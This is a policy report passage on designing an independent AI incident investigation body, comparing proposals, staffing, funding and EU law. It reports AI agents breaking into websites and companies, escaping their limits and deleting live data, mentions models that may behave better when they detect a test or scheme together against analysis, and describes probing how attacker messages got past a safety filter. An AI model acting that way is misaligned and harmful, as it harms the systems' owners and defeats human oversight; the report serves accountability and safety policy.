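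Checking the answers, at two days for each of the 1,360 causes, would take another 12 people. Adding them and the nine who sort the reports would bring the total to about 150 when m is 0.3. This is still far fewer people than full investigations would need, but companies would know that nobody was likely to look closely at their answers. The body could discourage careless or misleading answers by opening a full investigation into a few of these cases each year without warning.

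### Finding the people

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has had trouble keeping even 42 people. Its *CSB FY 2025 Budget Request* describes "significant attrition" in recent years, and the federal hiring freeze then stopped the agency from filling vacancies for technical specialists and supervisors. The CSB recruits from an industry with a long tradition of safety engineering, whereas few people have ever investigated a serious AI incident.

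The same names already recur across investigations. METR, for example, has been involved in examining the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents. A public body that hired 20 people with this experience might leave the outside evaluators badly short of staff. It would also compete with AI developers, which can probably pay such people more than $340,000, the total cost of a CSB employee.

Not everyone on a team needs that background, however. Two specialists could run the replays and interpret the transcripts while three others handled the deployer's software, the interviews and the company's decisions. For example, an experienced accident investigator from another industry could have questioned OpenAI's staff about the June alert. With 72 cases a year at 400 days each, teams of this kind would need about 78 other investigators and 52 AI specialists, and even that many specialists would be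 hard to find in the first few years.

### What AI could take over

AI analysis could reduce the days per case, but by less than its reading speed suggests. Suppose 150 of the 400 days go on reading and sorting records, and the other 250 on interviews, negotiations over access, replay, drafting and review. If AI did nine-tenths of the reading and people spent 30 days checking it, a case would take 295 days, and the staff needed with m at 0.3 would fall from 130 to about 96. Reducing staff much further would require AI to take over other parts of the work. It could probably design and run many of the replays and write first drafts, but interviews with engineers who are afraid of losing their jobs would be harder to hand over.

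The largest cases, such as the Hugging Face attack, could not be investigated without AI, so the 18 days on site already reflect an enormous saving of time. If each of the 72 cases used about $400,000 in API credits, as that one did, the credits would cost about $29 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the cost of the 130 staff. Most cases would need far less, since a typical deployer's incident might involve one conversation and a few thousand replays.

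AI could also help sort incident reports, a task where its mistakes would matter less. The OECD's monitor already finds incidents automatically, and METR used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents and a Claude model to grade their severity. Software that grouped 2,000 reports by model version and type of failure would give investigators a list of possible shared causes to test.

The main objection is that investigators might not be able to trust the model that analyses the transcripts. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that using one of the models under investigation might be fine now, but would fail catastrophically if models were really scheming together. The method would then be least reliable in the most important cases. An unrelated model could repeat part of the analysis, but it might share some of the same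 weaknesses, especially if its developer had trained it similarly. People would still have to read a random sample of the original transcripts, so some of the 30 days of checking would remain however good the models became.

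## Proposals for an AI investigation body

Researchers have been proposing an AI equivalent of the NTSB for about ten years. The early proposals focused on independence from industry, and those written since the Hugging Face attack go into more detail about the evidence investigators would need.

### A board for algorithms

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in a 2017 lecture in London. A year earlier he had argued that faulty or biased algorithms needed independent oversight when an organisation plans a system, while the system is running and after a disaster. He modelled the oversight after a disaster on the NTSB. In 2017 an "algorithm" usually meant a program that one organisation built and ran itself, such as one for scoring loan applicants, so the split between developers and deployers rarely came up.

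*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) explains why CSET recommended an independent agency, starting from problems with existing incident data. Two public databases were trying to record every AI incident in the news, but they used different categories, which made them hard to compare. In American healthcare, voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced inconsistent records. Dixon and Frase therefore wanted companies to report certain incidents by law, anyone else to be able to report voluntarily, and everyone to use a standard format.

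The investigation agency would draw its cases from this system. Companies could use its findings to improve their designs, and policymakers to write better rules. Dixon and Frase also argued that all this was easier to set up while the stakes were fairly low, and warned that the time to do so was running out.

In *Message Incoming*, published three months later, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a more modest option, a voluntary reporting hub at NIST. They chose NIST because, like NASA in aviation, it has no enforcement role. The hub's staff could follow up credible reports of threats but would mostly collect and share information. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with $14.4 million for the Chemical Safety Board, which does conduct investigations.

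### An investigator that gives orders

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research proposed a much more powerful agency for a much narrower set of cases, limited to threats that could kill thousands of people.

Before releasing one of the most capable systems, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system doesn't threaten national security. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person with no hacking experience to find and exploit security flaws. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in the case. The developer would have 24 hours from discovering an incident to report it to the agency. The agency could help contain the incident, investigate the cause and then order changes at every relevant developer.

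Ortega works through an example in which an attacker uses a model to write convincing scam emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that nobody could get around the model's safeguards, so this counts as an incident, and the developer reports it after six hours. Twenty days later, with the threat contained, the agency starts looking for the cause. It has a log of everything the attacker typed and the model produced. By changing the attacker's messages a little at a time and rerunning the model, investigators find which parts got past the safety filter. They then write new messages that would also have got past it, and every developer has to test its models against them before release.

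This would use one company's failure to test the whole industry within weeks, which no existing AI law does. But a developer could reduce how many incidents it had to report by claiming less in its national security case. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case in advance and insist on some broad claims. He leaves open how the scheme would treat open-weight models and whether a government agency would have the skills to do the work.

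His definition also applies only to systems that the public can use, though he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. Even with that extension, the scheme would not cover the heater. Without it, the scheme would have covered the Hugging Face attack only through the one agent in twenty that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Pledges, invitations and legal duties

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from some rules while they test products under the state's supervision. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, argued in 2026 that the office had no clear process for dealing with products that failed. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, she proposed that state officials, developers and industry experts investigate together and focus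 on prevention rather than enforcement. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

Her main reason was public trust, which she thought depended on what regulators and companies do after something goes wrong. The sandbox also gives the state some leverage, since a company that wants an exemption has a reason to cooperate. But if the company built its product on someone else's model, that model's developer may not have promised anything. The office would also examine failures of products it had exempted, much as the FAA would have judged its own helicopter route. Sipics thought a national version was "a ways off".

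After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of developers. According to The Decoder, it also wanted investigators to judge whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of the misbehaviour. METR's own investigators then accepted far less access from OpenAI than METR had said a thorough investigation would need.

GovAI's September policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, drew on that experience. Kara thought the voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons but had left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. He also noted that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, government testers and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. He therefore recommended that independent investigations be compulsory.

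### What Congress has considered

Only the two bills for a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board would create anything like an investigation board for AI. Other bills from 2026 would give the government more information or more control. The Secure AI Development Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July, is meant to improve the tracking and processing of AI incidents, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER AI Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, combines incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency authority, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the Hugging Face attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

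The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go furthest, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

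### The designs compared

| Proposal | What starts an investigation | Who it covers | Access and compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman, 2017 | A serious failure | Organisations that rely on important algorithms | Modelled on the NTSB |
| Dixon and Frase, 2024 | A significant incident | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Compulsory reports of certain incidents |
| Ortega, 2025 | Any event that weakens a claim in a national security case | Developers of the most capable public systems | Legal power over documents, logs and the model |
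| Sipics, 2026 | Direct harm involving generative AI | Companies in Utah's sandbox | Cooperation under a pledge |
| METR, 2026 | The worst misbehaviour by AI agents | Developers | Models, transcripts, staff and training data, by agreement |
| GovAI, 2026 | A serious incident or near-miss, including in testing | Developers of the most capable models | A legal duty, with rules on which data to keep |

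The proposals also differ in what happens to the findings.

| Proposal | Independence | Publication | Link to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | A national board | Modelled on the NTSB | Advice |
| Dixon and Frase | An independent agency | Lessons for the public as well as companies | Recommendations to companies and policymakers |
| Ortega | A government agency that also enforces | Not a stated aim | Binding orders to all relevant developers |
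| Sipics | A state office working with companies | Companies pledge to publish | The same office supervises the products |
| METR | Outside researchers lead or review the work | Basic facts early, if possible | An opinion on the developer's planned repairs |
| GovAI | Independent investigators | Lessons shared across the industry | Checks that developers carry out their plans |

Deployers get the least attention in these proposals. Dixon and Frase's agency could have investigated the Replit deletion, but most of the newer proposals concentrate on developers of the strongest models, who had caused the incidents in the news. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this focus too narrow. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can run on their own computer could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device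 to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no developer would have logs of it.

The voluntary designs share the weakness that companies may not join. The American rail regulator set up a confidential scheme for reporting near-misses, modelled on aviation's successful scheme and, like it, run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The paper suggests that the same could happen in AI, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

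Funding may matter as much as legal powers. At the Chemical Safety Board's cost per employee, 130 investigators would cost about $43 million a year, and Congress would decide each year whether to provide it. A levy on developers would avoid that yearly decision, but with so few developers, one or two companies could provide much of the budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five leading developers, government staff could be faster and more independent at testing safety before release than a new industry of private assessors. The same is probably true of investigations at developers, but less clearly of investigations at thousands of deployers, where a public body would need outside help or a way to choose very few cases.

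### One AI body or investigators in every sector?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to summarise patients' notes. The tool leaves out a drug allergy, and a doctor prescribes that drug. A medical investigator would ask why neither the doctor nor the pharmacist checked the original notes, while an AI investigator would ask whether the model tends to drop such details from long documents. Either could write a sensible report that missed the part of the explanation the other would look for.

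Sector regulators already have legal powers over hospitals, banks and airlines, and they know what good practice is in those sectors. They are also closer to the organisations that receive complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a European Commission poll of people who had reported problems with products. Of these, 81 per cent had told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. The hospital would probably hear about the allergy long before the model's developer did.

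However, the same model may also summarise insurance claims and court files. If health, finance and justice had separate investigators, each might see one odd case and treat it as a local mistake. Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, which the government calls a "context-based approach". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports incident reporting partly because investigations of root causes could then produce lessons across sectors.

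The shortage of specialists is another reason for a single body, because a dozen regulators would compete for the same few people. The NTSB avoids this by using one set of laboratories for aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation, and agencies that don't regulate have less reason to do so. For example, a health regulator that had approved the summarising tool might be embarrassed by a series of reports about its failures.

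The best arrangement is probably a small AI body that works with investigators from other fields. Whoever received a report would send it to one place. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does something similar, taking reports of incidents ranging from railway accidents to pollution and passing them to the right agency. Without a central recipient, reports can end up scattered. Poison control centres, hospitals, most state governments and several federal and international agencies all collect or share reports of pesticide poisoning. This catches more cases, but somebody has to be responsible for noticing patterns across them.

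Investigators could decide which body leads by replaying the incident without the hospital's own instructions and settings. If the tool still drops allergies, other users are at risk and the AI body should take over. If the problem disappears, the medical investigators should keep the case and borrow an AI specialist. This rule would require access to the model within days, so it wouldn't work if the AI body had to negotiate with the developer each time.

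### Advice or orders

Ortega would let his agency require changes because he thinks the threats are too serious to depend on voluntary compliance. The NTSB's record partly supports him. The FAA had two decades to act on the NTSB's advice about ADS-B In, and Tesla went 881 days without formally answering a recommendation.

But his historical examples don't show that combining the roles makes change faster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigates accidents and writes rules. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry power station in 1975, it started a research programme, and it issued new fire safety rules in 1980. In aviation, where the roles are mostly separate, the FAA required stronger cockpit doors within months of the September 11 attacks. How quickly rules change seems to depend at least as much on how difficult the fix is and how many people agree that it is necessary.

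The combined role also makes it harder to get honest accounts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* concluded that systems meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies responsible are rare, because the two aims often need opposite designs.

An agency that orders a repair has an incentive to believe the repair worked. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing its software fix, so if the NTSB had ordered that fix, it would now be investigating its own decision.

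Investigators need to give some orders, mainly to preserve models and logs. These orders should last until the investigation ends, because a fixed end date would give a company a reason to wait for the order to expire. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a plan for government tests before release on similar grounds, because developers could go ahead with a release if the testers missed a deadline.

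In an emergency, such as when a model is still attacking somebody, the government can't wait for a report on the causes. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to intervene, so investigators wouldn't need it.

Separating investigation from rulemaking and enforcement works only if somebody else makes the rules and punishes offenders, which is doubtful for AI in the United States. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the federal hacking law requires proof that the attacker accessed a computer intentionally, so nobody may be clearly responsible when an AI agent breaks in by itself. The United States also has no AI regulator to receive recommendations, as the FAA does in aviation.

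Congress could at least require developers to respond publicly to each of the investigation body's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. There are only about five leading developers, so journalists and customers could easily compare the responses. To reach deployers, the body could address its recommendations to developers and cloud companies. For example, it could ask them to stop agents from deleting live data unless a deployer has deliberately allowed it. Thousands of deployers would then get the change without having to read the recommendation.

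### Separating the roles under the EU AI Act

European aviation law separates investigation from regulation more clearly than the AI Act does. A 2010 regulation requires each EU country to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulators. The regulators may send advisers to an investigation but can't run it. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply.

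| Job | EU aviation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the safety rules | The EU's aviation safety agency and national regulators | The AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most products |
| Find the causes of accidents | Independent investigation authorities | Mainly the company, though the regulators can investigate too |
| Punish companies | Regulators and courts | The Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most products |

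The Hugging Face attack shows why the difference matters. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody died, and the damage is hard to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI may therefore have reported voluntarily and then been investigated as a result, by an office whose parent body can fine it. Other companies may now be less willing to volunteer reports.

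The Commission could separate the roles a little without changing the law, by keeping a permanent team of the independent experts Article 92 lets it appoint and promising to publish their findings. But the experts would be working for the Commission, which could still use those findings to impose a fine.

A fuller separation would need an amendment. A new European investigation authority would have priority access to the evidence, and the law would protect what employees told it. The AI Office would take part as an adviser, as aviation regulators do, and investigators could examine whether its supervision had contributed to the incident. A single European authority makes more sense for general-purpose models than the national authorities used in aviation, because there are few developers to cover and few people who can investigate them. National authorities could join an investigation when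 the evidence was at a hospital or a bank.

Such an authority could also address a gap in responsibility between developers and deployers. Ansari cites research which found that the Act puts duties on developers but leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unsettled. Courts and legislators may take years to settle it, but an investigator that doesn't assign liability could start work before then.

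### Defining an AI crash

AI has no agreed equivalent of an air crash, which everybody can recognise. Fischer and Presta write that none of the cases in which agents escaped their limits has clearly met the definition in California's law, or the very similar definitions that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. If it is unclear what triggers an investigation, an investigation body could spend its first years arguing about which cases it may take.

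Other industries deal with this by listing events that must be reported even if they cause no harm. In 2024 the operator of a nuclear power station in Connecticut had to report that part of its containment, a barrier against radiation leaks, had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. The NTSB's list includes any fire during a flight. A list for AI could include an agent using a password that nobody gave it, acting on a system outside its task or deleting live data without permission. These would cover the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the Replit deletion. The list would still miss the heater fault, which would need a separate rule based on repeated complaints about the same model.

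However, companies can exploit a list. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites research which found that companies in those states didn't report a breach even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. The list should therefore determine what companies have to report, but investigators should be free to look into incidents that aren't on it, a freedom the Cyber Safety Review Board didn't have.

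### Causes that nobody can find

Ortega accepts that no tool can yet reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, whereas metallurgists can often tell from a broken bolt why it broke. His investigators would look inside the model only to speed up their tests of inputs and outputs. Repairs are uncertain too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* says that harmful behaviour by a model may happen only some of the time and is harder to remove than an ordinary security flaw, which a company can patch.

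Investigators don't always need a complete explanation, though. The Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how hackers had stolen Microsoft's key, but it still showed that the key should have been retired years earlier. Replit separated its customers' databases without knowing why the model had not followed its instructions. When the cause is somewhere in the model's training, investigators can often recommend limits on what the model may do.

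Proving that a repair has worked may be harder. A model may behave better in replays only because it detects signs of a test. AISI couldn't rule this out with Anthropic's newer models. A board might have to keep its recommendation open until the model had behaved well in ordinary use for some time.

### Models that change faster than reports

Even if a developer replaces a model before an investigation ends, the cause of the incident may remain. OpenAI's staff allowed a test to continue after an alert in June, and they could have made the same decision with a newer model.

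Investigators can also publish in stages, as the NTSB did with its urgent recommendations after the Washington collision. METR has suggested that narrow early investigations could establish the basic facts before a full one. Publishing conclusions early is riskier than publishing facts early, as METR and Redwood found when their last visit to OpenAI changed their understanding of the attack. Investigators should therefore use a first report to describe what happened and recommend precautions that are sensible whatever the motive, and address the motive later.

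Even in aviation, investigators don't always publish their reports. Safety advocates complained in November 2026 that agencies around the world had not published enough accident reports to produce useful recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). A law that created an AI board should set deadlines for the board's reports and require it to explain any delay publicly.

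### Incidents that cross borders

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

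Australia could investigate its own website, but an American company held the transcripts and the model. Aviation has had a treaty for this problem since the 1940s. Under its rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. If the crash happens outside any country's territory, the country of registration leads. For AI, the country where the harm happened could likewise lead, and investigators from the developer's country could help it get the evidence. When the harm is spread across many countries, as with a fault that affects shops everywhere, the developer's country could lead.

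Such an agreement would work less well for open-weight models, because a developer's government might refuse to take part, though investigators could at least run the model themselves. For the incidents of 2026, the more immediate obstacle is that the United States has no AI investigators with the power to demand records. The developers were American, so other countries would have depended on such investigators.
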